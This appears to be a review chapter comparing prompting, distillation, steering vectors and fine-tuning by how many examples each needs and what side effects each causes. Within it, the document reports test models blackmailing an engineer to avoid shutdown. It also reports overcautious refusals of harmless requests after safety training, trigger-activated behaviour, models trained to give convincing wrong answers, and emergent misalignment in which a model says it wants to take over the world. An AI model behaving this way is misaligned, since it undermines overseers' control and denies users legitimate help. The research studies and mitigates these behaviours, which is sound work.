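Ye and colleagues changed steps 3 and 4 so that the student writes the answer itself, without the prompt, and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each token. The loss at each token is

Σ p(w) · log[p(w)/q(w)]

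where p(w) is the student's probability for token w, q(w) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the 256 tokens that the student considers likeliest. An ordinary pair gives one correct token at each position, while this method gives a target probability for hundreds. It also trains the student on its own text, which removes the exposure bias.

Ye and colleagues tested two prompts, one for multiple-choice medical questions and one for judging whether a statement violates safety standards. Training took 50 steps of 128 questions each, so it used at most 6,400 different questions. The table shows accuracy on 500 test questions.

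| Task and model | No prompt | With prompt | Trained on teacher's answers | Trained on student's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
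| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

Every trained model beat the prompt it was imitating, even though the method used no human-written answers. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the models also got practice at the task, which helps explain the result. The prompts probably required data too, because they came from an automatic prompt optimiser, and such programs typically score candidate prompts on examples.

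Distillation also saves money on long prompts. At the price assumed earlier, a 32,000-token prompt costs $32,000 over a million calls. Running the teacher with that prompt once for each of 6,400 training questions costs about $205, plus the cost of training. But each new prompt needs its own training run, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) considers too slow for interactive use.

### Training a character

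Maiya and colleagues used a prompted teacher to give a model a whole personality. They trained three small models on 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and secretly malicious. For each persona, a person wrote about ten first-person statements and a few relevant prompts for each statement, and a model expanded the prompts into a longer list. The teacher, a larger model with the statements in its input, answered these prompts and those from *LIMA*. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements. Each pair of answers became a preference pair, and the model trained on about six million tokens of these pairs with DPO.

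The trained model then writes 12,000 texts about its own character. In 10,000 of them it responds to one of ten requests, such as to write its own biography, and the other 2,000 are conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts adds about eight million tokens of training, and this second stage made the personas more stable. In one test, the original model answered a question and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier that identified personas from the text scored 0.79 out of 1 on Llama's follow-ups after the first stage and 0.95 after both.

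Maiya and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with prompted and steered ones. The prompt contained the same statements, and they derived the steering vector from answers written with that prompt. They then told each model to drop any role-play. Prompted personas often disappeared. Steered personas lasted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas lasted best on average. A judge model also compared the coherence of the answers.

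| Share of comparisons won by the fine-tuned model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Against steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The three finished recipes compared here did not use the same data. Fine-tuning used 14 million tokens and a larger teacher, while the researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand to 0.7, 4 and 525 for the three models. The model that judged coherence had also written the preferred answers, so it may have favoured a familiar style. The researchers report only one amount of data, so we can't tell from this study whether one million tokens would have worked as well as 14 million.

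The paper reports little or no loss of general ability, except with the malicious persona. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to about 48% with both benign personas tested. A developer who wants a model to be honest about uncertainty should check for a similar drop.

### When reasons matter more than count

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, tests more directly how much the number of examples matters. The researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and trained the model on only those in which it had behaved well, which barely helped. They then used context distillation again, generating answers with an extra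 instruction, for example telling the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, and removing the instruction before training. The new answers more often explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
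| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows have the same number of answers, but the content differs. The results were similar when the researchers cut a subset of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each. Better answers therefore reduced harmful actions by 12 percentage points without adding examples, while nearly tripling the data after that reduced them by only two more.

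In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training data look much less like the test. This set matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. It also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where a model gains little from merely having learned to pass the original tests. The set's quality depended heavily on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

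Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model should learn why an action is right and not only see it done. The evidence fits this, but the extra instructions also specified values such as deference to human decisions and openness. The improvement might come partly from stating those values more often. An experiment that kept the values fixed and removed only the explanations would show how much the explanations contribute.

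Variety can also matter more than quantity. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 articles from wikiHow, where the questions are much more alike. The first model's answers were significantly more helpful. Removing the quality filter from the Stack Exchange data lowered ratings by about half a point on a six-point scale, but adding more data of the same kind helped little. At Anthropic, adding descriptions of software tools to the training conversations made later training reduce harmful actions faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

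Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less benefit from training a model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the right action. The model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. But in realistic conversations it did about as well as a model trained on stories of AIs that choose the wrong action, and on autonomous tasks the documents made no difference on average.

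The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Anthropic's documents described the model's intended character in detail, and Anthropic then trained the model on conversations and harmlessness. After training on its own documents, OpenAI trained its model on reasoning and coding, and deliberately left out safety training. No experiment has yet isolated which difference matters, but OpenAI's result shows that training on hundreds of millions of tokens describing good conduct can fail to change behaviour outside the situations described.

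### Fine-tuning that amounts to a steering vector

Fine-tuning sometimes changes a model much as adding a single vector does. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train a Gemma model on tasks that require it to infer something not stated in the training data. In one task, they trained the model to choose the riskier of two options without labelling which was risky, then tested whether it described itself as risk-seeking. Other tasks replace the name of a city or a mathematical function with a code name.

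The researchers applied LoRA to one layer and recorded what it added to the activations at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along a single line, so training had in effect found one direction, b in the formula Wh + (a·h)·b. The researchers then froze the weights and trained a steering vector directly, which did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks. They hypothesize that the model already represents concepts such as risk-taking, and that both methods find a direction that activates them.

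A fourth task required the model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Surprisingly, training a constant vector was enough for this too, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, probably because the vector changed which earlier tokens the later attention layers responded to. But neither LoRA nor the vector enabled the model to report that it had a trigger, so the experiment does not show whether some behaviours need LoRA.

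Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the same pattern in models trained on sequences of numbers. They told a model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it write the sequences. They filtered out any reference to the animal and used LoRA to train a copy of the model on 10,000 of these samples. The copy came to prefer the same animal, and its activations shifted in nearly the same direction as the prompt shifts them. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference. Across 16 animals, the copies generally learned the preferences that a steering vector could produce, and they learned none of the four that it could not.

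If fine-tuning only has to find one direction, a few dozen to a few hundred good examples might be enough, as with difference in means, and more data would soon stop helping. Blank and colleagues used 10,000 samples in their experiment, which is consistent with this because number sequences carry only a faint trace of the preference. Wang and colleagues also found that training runs with different random seeds produced quite different vectors for the same function. Several directions can therefore have the same effect, which makes it easier to find one with a small dataset.

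Fine-tuning's extra capacity can be a handicap here. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to every layer, the model almost completely failed the city and function tests, probably because it had memorised the training examples. For a behaviour that resembles a general tendency, it makes sense to try a trained vector first. This advice applies less to full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues found that with full fine-tuning, models learned the teacher's vector less strongly and less consistently, and the hidden preferences did not transfer.

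One direction may be enough to make a model admit uncertainty more often, but not to teach it when to do so. Most of the examples beyond the first hundred or so would probably be used to teach it when, so they should include plenty of questions that the model answers correctly and without hedging.

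## Studies that give every method the same data

Separate studies of prompting, steering and fine-tuning use different models, behaviours and tests, so their learning curves can't be compared directly. Studies that compare the methods on the same data are scarce. Ostermann and colleagues noted in 2026 that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning. The question dates from 2023, when advocates of steering predicted that it would need fewer examples than fine-tuning and that using both would add their benefits together.

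### The dispute over contrastive activation addition

Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered Llama 2 Chat models with vectors added at every token after the user's prompt. They computed each vector as a difference in means over pairs, such as a factual and a hallucinated answer. The vectors changed the models' behaviour even when the models had also been fine-tuned or given a standing instruction, with little loss of ability. In a post about the work, *Steering Llama-2 with contrastive activation additions*, Panickssery, Schulz and colleagues (2024) reported that a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) worked better than either supervised fine-tuning or demonstrations at making answers more or less sycophantic.

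Critics objected that the training data were multiple-choice questions, while the test asked for written answers. Fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to pick a letter, and a developer who wanted less sycophantic prose would train on prose. The result may therefore show only that steering carries over better from one format to another, not that it needs fewer examples. On the more useful task of reducing sycophancy, subtracting the vector and fine-tuning each left so little sycophancy that the test couldn't show whether combining them helped.

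The critics also doubted that steering itself was the reason fewer examples were needed. They argued that a contrastive pair makes each example more informative by cancelling out whatever its two texts have in common, and that fine-tuning can use the same pairs through preference optimisation. After seeing a further comparison, one critic accepted that steering can need fewer examples than LoRA in some cases, and that the pairs were not always the reason, but added that badly chosen learning rates might still explain the gap. That reservation applies equally to the larger studies that followed.

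### AxBench and SteerScope

AxBench, released in 2025, compared the methods on 500 concepts, using 72 texts that contain each concept and 72 that don't. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning and then steering vectors. To check the judge model that produced the scores, AxBench had five people each rate 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings agreed with theirs about as closely as theirs agreed with one another, but the agreement was only moderate in both cases, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.57.

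Yang and colleagues built on this design in SteerScope (October 2026), the evaluation suite behind their study of side effects. It covers 23 methods, plus a control vector made from randomly shuffled labels, on the Gemma-2 models with two and nine billion weights. A DeepSeek model wrote 144 labelled texts for each concept, which the researchers cut to 72, 36, 12 and 6. A separate test used five sets of 24.

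The methods don't all get the same thing out of 24 texts:

- LoRA, LoReFT and full fine-tuning train only on texts that contain the concept, which is 12 of the 24 if the sample is balanced.
- Difference in means uses both kinds of text but never sees a description of the concept.
- PSR, the method that imitates a prompt, uses the texts and also a written instruction.
- HyperSteer and FLAS read a description, and their shared network lets each concept benefit from the texts for the others.
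- The two prompting baselines get only the description. In one, a model turns it into a longer instruction, and in the other it goes into a fixed sentence.

The study didn't put the 24 texts into the prompt as demonstrations, so it compares a description with examples more than it compares different uses of the same examples. The description also gives prompting an advantage because the judge scores answers against it, while difference in means has to estimate the concept from the texts.

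### What 24 texts buy

The table shows how much each method raised the overall score of the nine-billion-parameter model. The gains for 144 texts come from a test with different concepts and instructions, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Method | Gain with 24 texts | Gain with 144 texts | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written instruction (no texts) | 1.06 | 1.03 | n/a |
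| PSR, every layer | 0.91 | 1.18 | 78% |
| HyperSteer | 0.71 | 0.91 | 78% |
| LoReFT | 0.59 | 0.92 | 64% |
| RePS | 0.58 | 0.88 | 66% |
| PSR, one layer | 0.47 | 0.93 | 50% |
| Full fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 0.32 | 0.59 | 54% |
| Difference in means | 0.21 | 0.35 | 60% |
| FLAS | 0.17 | 0.85 | 20% |
| LoRA | 0.09 | 0.69 | 14% |

An instruction with no examples beat every method trained on 24 texts, but PSR at every layer beat the instruction when trained on 144. The pattern was the same on the smaller model, where the instruction scored 0.79 against PSR's 0.63 in the 24-text comparison, and 0.84 against 0.95 in the 144-text comparison.

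These figures also show how SteerScope's measure of sample efficiency can flatter a weak method. The formula is

recovery(n) = 100 · G(n) / G(144)

where G(n) is the gain in overall score with n texts. Difference in means looks good by this measure. In the researchers' own curves, it and HyperSteer kept a relatively large fraction of their effect with only a few texts, while all-layer PSR, FLAS, LoRA and ReFT-r1 needed more. But compare difference in means with single-layer PSR in the table. Difference in means keeps 60% of its effect and PSR keeps 50%, yet PSR's gain is more than twice as large. Yang and colleagues leave out methods whose full gain is below 0.1, which removes the least stable ratios but not this problem.

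A low gain at 24 texts can also result from the steering strengths, which were chosen on the full data. A vector averaged from a sixth of the data contains √6, or about 2.4, times as much noise. If the program adds the raw difference, the old strength pushes the activations much further in unrelated directions, and a lower strength might work better, as Bas and Novak found for small datasets. If the program first scales the vector to a fixed length, noise takes up part of that length and weakens the intended push, so a higher strength might work better. Either way, a developer might get a larger gain from 24 texts by using further questions to retune the strength.

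The same problem may explain LoRA's results. On the larger model, LoRA gained less than half as much as difference in means. On the smaller model it gained 0.39, while difference in means gained 0.03, not much more than the control vector's −0.02. LoRA's learning rate was 0.005 on the larger model and 0.0009 on the smaller one, and the paper lists no separate settings for smaller training sets. A rate that works for 72 texts could easily be wrong for 12, and that seems likelier than the smaller model being so much better at learning from so few texts.

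Plain vectors trained by gradient descent did even worse on the larger model, gaining nothing with 24 texts and 0.06 with 144. Poor settings seem to explain this result too, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* raised such a vector's score tenfold by also training its strength. SteerScope is therefore good evidence of how these recipes perform as published, but weak evidence of how many examples LoRA or a trained vector needs with the best settings.

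A single draw of 24 texts can also do much worse than the average of five. On the smaller model, the standard deviation between draws for a typical concept was 0.10 for LoRA and 0.12 for all-layer PSR. If the draws follow a normal distribution, nine in ten would gain at least about 0.26 with LoRA, compared with an average of 0.39, and 0.47 with PSR, compared with an average of 0.63. Full fine-tuning varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.16 around an average gain of 0.37. The prompting baselines use no texts, so they don't vary between draws.

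### More of the concept, more side effects

With all 144 texts, PSR applied at every layer raised the larger model's score for including the concept by 1.30 points out of 2. It also lowered the eleven scores by an average of 12 percentage points, a composite side effect of 0.12. On both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the model-written instruction also did more damage.

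This result depends on the weight given to each of the eleven scores, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the instruction on both measures. When they concentrated the weight on a few scores, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. A developer who cares about one ability might therefore find a steering method that beats the instruction on both measures.

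An advantage of steering is that the developer can increase its strength. An instruction has no such setting, but changing its wording can also produce more of a behaviour, with more side effects, as a stronger vector can. SteerScope's fixed sentence told the model to include the concept even if the answer made no sense. On the larger model, this raised the concept score by 1.45 and lowered relevance to the question by 0.51. The model-written instruction raised the concept score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

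Weak steering occasionally improved other abilities instead. Some vectors raised the smaller model's scores on the MMLU exam at low strength, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The improvement therefore depended on the direction, and not just any small disturbance would produce it.

Yang and colleagues also trained the methods on English texts and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the instruction kept all of its gain in overall score, and LoRA and all-layer PSR kept 92%. Difference in means kept 46% on the smaller model and 88% on the larger one. The concept usually still appeared in the new languages, but the rest of the answer got worse. Of the 13 methods with a substantial effect on the smaller model, 11 reduced relevance more than they had in English. So a developer who collects examples in one language should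 test for side effects in the others, even if the behaviour seems to transfer.

### Ten completions and 200 labels

Hsu and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning at even smaller sizes. Their method, CLAS (contextual linear activation steering), changes the activation at each layer to

h + (c·h + c₀)·d

CLAS steers along a direction d, which comes from labelled prompts and stays fixed. The steering strength is c·h + c₀, so it depends on the activation h. The weights c and the number c₀ come from training on prompt-completion pairs with the same loss as fine-tuning. If c is zero, CLAS becomes ordinary steering with one fixed strength per layer.

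The researchers compared CLAS with fixed-strength steering along the same directions, with rank-1 LoRA, and with a version of ReFT that has nearly the same formula as CLAS. The main difference is that CLAS gets the direction d from labelled prompts, while ReFT learns it from completions. The researchers group ReFT with fine-tuning, but it leaves the model's weights frozen, so it counts as trained steering here.

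Each of the 11 tasks requires the model to do something that its prompt doesn't ask for or forbids. For example, the model must solve a programming problem in C++ when the prompt names no language, translate a quotation into Chinese and French, or reason step by step when told to give only the final answer. The table shows average accuracy over the tasks, with 50 test prompts per task.

| Completions | Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
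|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed strength | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| 10 | CLAS | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| 10 | LoRA | 56.8% | 71.7% | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| 10 | ReFT | 59.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 77.2% |
| 100 | CLAS | 68.5% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 90.8% |
| 100 | LoRA | 75.5% | 87.7% | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| 100 | ReFT | 74.0% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 79.8% |
| 450 | CLAS | 69.6% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 90.1% |
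| 450 | LoRA | 68.7% | 86.6% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| 450 | ReFT | 73.5% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 85.9% |

With ten completions, CLAS was well ahead of LoRA on the three larger models. With 100, the gap almost closed on two of them, and LoRA moved ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is based on 550 test answers and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences could be chance. The lead at ten completions is too large to be chance, but there are several other reasons for caution.

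**Labelled prompts.** CLAS also used up to 200 labelled prompts for each task, plus up to 100 more to choose the settings of the classifier that finds the direction d. LoRA and ReFT used none. With ten completions and a random d, which needs no labels, CLAS scored 46.5%, 72.4%, 63.1% and 65.6% on the four models, in the order of the table. The labelled prompts therefore added roughly 12 to 22 points. Without them, CLAS was about level with LoRA on the Qwen model and worse on all three Llama models, so its advantage at ten completions came from the labelled prompts. That advantage is still useful to a developer, because labels take much less work to produce than completions, but it isn't evidence that steering learns more from the same ten examples.

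Random directions also did surprisingly well, though they scored only 25% on Llama-3.1-8B when the strength was fixed. Much of the control seems to come from learning when to steer and how strongly, which is possible from the ten completions even if the direction is arbitrary. Random directions worked for step-by-step reasoning, C++ and translation, but failed for elaborate vocabulary and first-person summaries.

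**Training settings.** Hsu and colleagues used the same learning rate, batches of ten and at most eight passes through the data for every dataset size. This allowed up to 8 training steps with ten completions, 80 with 100 and 360 with 450. The curves therefore show the combined effect of more examples and more training. LoRA got worse on all four models between 100 and 450 completions, which suggests that the settings didn't suit the larger set. With ten completions, eight steps may be too few for LoRA. CLAS could reach a useful strength within a few steps because its constant c₀ had a learning rate of 0.1 or 0.5, compared with 0.003 for everything else.

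Changing LoRA's rank and learning rate also affected its score, but in opposite directions on two models. Over ten of the tasks, rank 4 with a lower learning rate raised its score from 78.8% to 84.2% on the Qwen model, close to CLAS's 86.3%, but lowered it from 82.9% to 76.4% on Llama-3.1-8B.

Much of CLAS's lead comes from a single task, in which the model should comply with harmful requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS succeeded on 84% of these requests and LoRA on 1%. Without this task, CLAS's lead on that model falls from 8.1 points to 0.6 (83.5% against 82.9%), and LoRA and ReFT score higher than CLAS on the smallest model. CLAS still leads LoRA by 7.5 points on the Qwen model and by 10.5 on the largest Llama.

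The training completions for this task contain only the beginning of a compliant answer. LoRA and ReFT may have learned to write that beginning and stop, which the judge would mark as a failure. CLAS can only push along a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, so it was less able to learn to copy the fragment. If so, a restricted method has an advantage when examples are incomplete, and LoRA might do much better with full answers.

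### The instruction that the examples replace

The prompts in these tasks deliberately leave out what the developer wants. Hsu and colleagues also tested the original models with prompts that included it. For the harmful requests, this prompt just repeated the request, so it is fairer to leave that task out. On the other ten tasks, the Qwen model averaged 86.8% with an instruction and 86.3% with CLAS. Llama-3.1-8B averaged about 80% with an instruction and 83.5% with CLAS. The smallest model averaged 55.9% with an instruction, 58.3% with CLAS, 62.4% with LoRA and 65.1% with ReFT.

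For models with seven billion weights or more, a one-sentence instruction did about as well as 200 labels and ten completions. Training helped the weakest model, which has one billion weights, more, probably because it follows instructions less well. On translating a quotation into two languages, for example, that model scored 46% with the instruction and 66% after ReFT.

One of the tasks resembles admitting uncertainty. The prompt tells the model to answer exam questions wrongly but convincingly, and the training data give correct answers. A comparison instruction told the model to answer correctly, and not to respond if it was unsure. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% with this instruction, 78% with CLAS and 84% with ReFT. But only the right letter earned credit, so a model that followed the instruction would lose points whenever it declined to answer. We therefore can't tell from these scores which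 method would make a model decline the right questions.

Fixed-strength steering, which is simpler than CLAS and uses fewer resources, worked about as well for some behaviours. Averaged over the four models, it scored 86% at turning negative film reviews positive, compared with 87.5% for CLAS, and did slightly better than CLAS at using elaborate vocabulary. For step-by-step reasoning, it scored 42%, compared with 76% for CLAS. The first two behaviours apply to the whole answer, whereas the model has to stop reasoning at some point to give its result.

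In a further experiment, the model had to fill in three fields of a structured record with a negative version of a text, a positive version and an exact copy, in that order. Steering at a fixed strength could not do this, because it pushed all three fields the same way. CLAS learned from ten completions to reverse its direction between fields and leave the copy almost untouched. Admitting uncertainty requires similar control, since a single answer may contain both a fact the model can reliably recall and a guess.

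### Damage to other tasks

Hsu and colleagues trained models on one task and then tested them on all 11 tasks, with proper instructions for each. Their published averages include the task they trained on, so a large gain on that task can hide losses on the others. The table shows the average change on only the other ten tasks, in percentage points, after training with ten completions.

| Trained to | Model | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
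|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Qwen2.5-7B | +1.4 | −1.4 | −4.2 | −9.2 |
| Reason step by step | Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −11.8 | −2.0 | −7.5 |
| Refuse toxic requests | Qwen2.5-7B | −15.5 | −4.3 | −20.1 | −18.7 |
| Refuse toxic requests | Llama-3.1-8B | −12.8 | −18.0 | −29.5 | −29.8 |
| Comply with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B | −9.5 | −16.0 | −61.5 | −50.6 |
| Comply with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B | −27.7 | −4.2 | −73.1 | −73.5 |

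Training with LoRA or ReFT to comply with harmful requests severely damaged performance on other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B could do almost none of them afterwards, which is consistent with it having learned to write a short opening and stop. CLAS did less damage, but its published average change for that model, −18.7 points, understates the harm to other tasks because it includes a 71-point gain in compliance with harmful requests. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 6%. Steering at a fixed strength raised compliance by 54 points and lowered scores on other tasks by only about four points.

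The losses from learning to refuse are partly desirable. For instance, some of the models began declining to summarise sexual content, which counts as an error on the summary task. But the drop was far too broad for such refusals to explain all of it. Llama-3.1-8B also lost 58 points on elaborate vocabulary with CLAS and 65 with LoRA. With only ten completions, the models learned to refuse, but they also refused requests that didn't call for it.

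### The results side by side

The next table collects the main results. "Trained steering" is whichever trained steering method did best in that row, which makes it look slightly better than it is. The CLAS rows exclude harmful requests at ten completions but include them at 450.

| Comparison | Model | Examples | Instruction alone | Fixed-strength vector | Trained steering | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
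| SteerScope, gain out of 2 | Gemma-2-2B | 24 texts | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 144 texts | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 24 texts | 1.06 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 144 texts | 1.03 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| CLAS, accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | 10 completions | 55.9% | 52.5% | 65.1% | 62.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 completions | 86.8% | 64.0% | 86.3% | 78.8% |
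| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 completions | about 80% | 74.6% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 450 completions | – | – | 73.5% | 68.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 450 completions | – | – | 89.5% | 86.6% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 450 completions | – | – | 86.4% | 82.1% |

Trained steering beat LoRA in every row, but a vector at a fixed strength beat it in only one. The early claim that steering needs fewer examples than fine-tuning is therefore better supported for the trained methods than for the averaged vectors that the dispute began with. The main reason to doubt even this is that neither study tuned LoRA separately for each amount of data, and a few runs with different learning rates might change several rows.

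All the models date from 2024, and most have fewer than ten billion weights. Size affects the results even within that range. LoRA and difference in means swapped ranks between the two Gemma models, and CLAS trailed LoRA on the smallest Llama but led it by ten points on the largest. The gain from the instruction was also about a third larger on the larger Gemma than on the smaller. Current models follow instructions far better than any of these, so prompting has probably become harder to beat for any behaviour that a developer can describe and the model will produce. How the other methods would rank on current models is unknown.

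The choice of concepts is a more serious limitation. Most of SteerScope's concepts are topics, words or styles, and an answer scores higher for including them whatever the question. A model that said "I'm not certain" in every answer would do very well on such a test but be useless. Of the behaviours in either study, refusing toxic requests comes closest to the running example, because the training data contain refusals of some requests and answers to others. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA reached 100% on that task's 50 test prompts after training on ten completions, but the same model lost an average of 30 points on everything else.

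## How side effects change with the amount of data

More examples reduce some side effects but not others, depending on the cause.

Side effects have three main causes. The first is noise from accidental features of the examples, which averages out as the developer adds more examples. The second is excess strength, where the developer pushes the model harder than the target behaviour requires. Better tuning fixes this. The third is entanglement, where the target behaviour shares internal mechanisms with other behaviours, so changing one changes the others. Collecting more examples of the target behaviour does not separate them.

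For a steering vector, all three fit into one formula. Suppose the direction that the contrastive pairs have in common is t + e, where t changes only the target behaviour and e changes other behaviours. Steering at strength α then adds

α·t + α·e + α·(averaged noise)

Adding more pairs shrinks the noise term but not α·e, which would explain why Hao and colleagues' larger model still lost exam accuracy with 89 pairs. Lowering α shrinks all the terms, including the useful one.

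Side effects of fine-tuning can grow with the dataset, because more data usually means more training steps and therefore a stronger intervention. Extra examples then reduce noise, but they also move the weights further, which changes both the target behaviour and any behaviour linked to it.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the best-studied case. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues fine-tuned early Llama models on 20,000 general examples plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of which were refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the models much less harmful. With 2,000, the seven-billion-weight model responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Standard ability tests did not reveal this overcaution. For example,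 accuracy on one set of reading questions was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

Newer models show the same trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that as safety examples were added, safety improved less and less while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut its unsafe responses on a broader set of tests from 26% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of overcaution, from 2% to 74%. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight model only on attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The model then refused 74 to 84% of harmless prompts worded like such attempts, up from 20 to 22%, and about a third of plain harmless prompts, up from 4.5%.

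*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes these side effects to similarities in how a model processes different prompts. Training the model to give a certain response to one prompt also makes that response more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to this similarity. If the model processes "How do I kill weeds?" much like "How do I kill my neighbour?", each refusal of the second in training makes it more likely to refuse the first. More refusals of the same kind make this entanglement worse.

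Other kinds of training example can reduce refusals of harmless requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, expanded the refusal data to 1,539 examples but kept the number of general examples fixed. The general share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and refusals of harmless requests nearly doubled. Restoring the share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests for advice on helping a friend in crisis until the training data included more examples of such requests. The test had only 34 harmless prompts, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. But *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had a similar result. Harmless training examples worked best when they closely resembled the requests that the model was learning to refuse.

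Side effects also depend on how the refusals are worded. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, and varied only how the safety examples were written. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Response to a harmful request in training | Harmless lookalikes answered | Harmful requests answered (two tests) |
|---|---|---|
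| A stock refusal, then the reason | 40% | 2%, 2% |
| Only the reason | 65% | 2%, 6% |
| Only the reason, naming what was requested | 75% | 4%, 5% |

The ranking was the same with larger safety sets. Unlike a specific reason, a stock refusal fits any prompt that looks dangerous.

This suggests that a developer who wants a model to admit uncertainty could do more harm than good by adding a thousand more examples of "I don't know". It also strengthens the case for including questions that the model can answer, especially ones that look as obscure as those it can't.

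### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour seemingly unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that it wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the misalignment appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions that Betley's team had chosen as interesting, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

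Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They fine-tuned the open models with LoRA on 5,400 code examples. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds.

They also tested the models at points during training. Each model saw every example only once, in batches of 128, so the number of examples it had seen is 128 times the number of steps. For a model that later became misaligned, the table lists the last point at which it was not yet significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

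| Model and seed | Examples seen | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 1,024 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 3,072 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 3,584 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B base, seed 200 | 4,096 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base, seed 200 | 4,608 | 99% |

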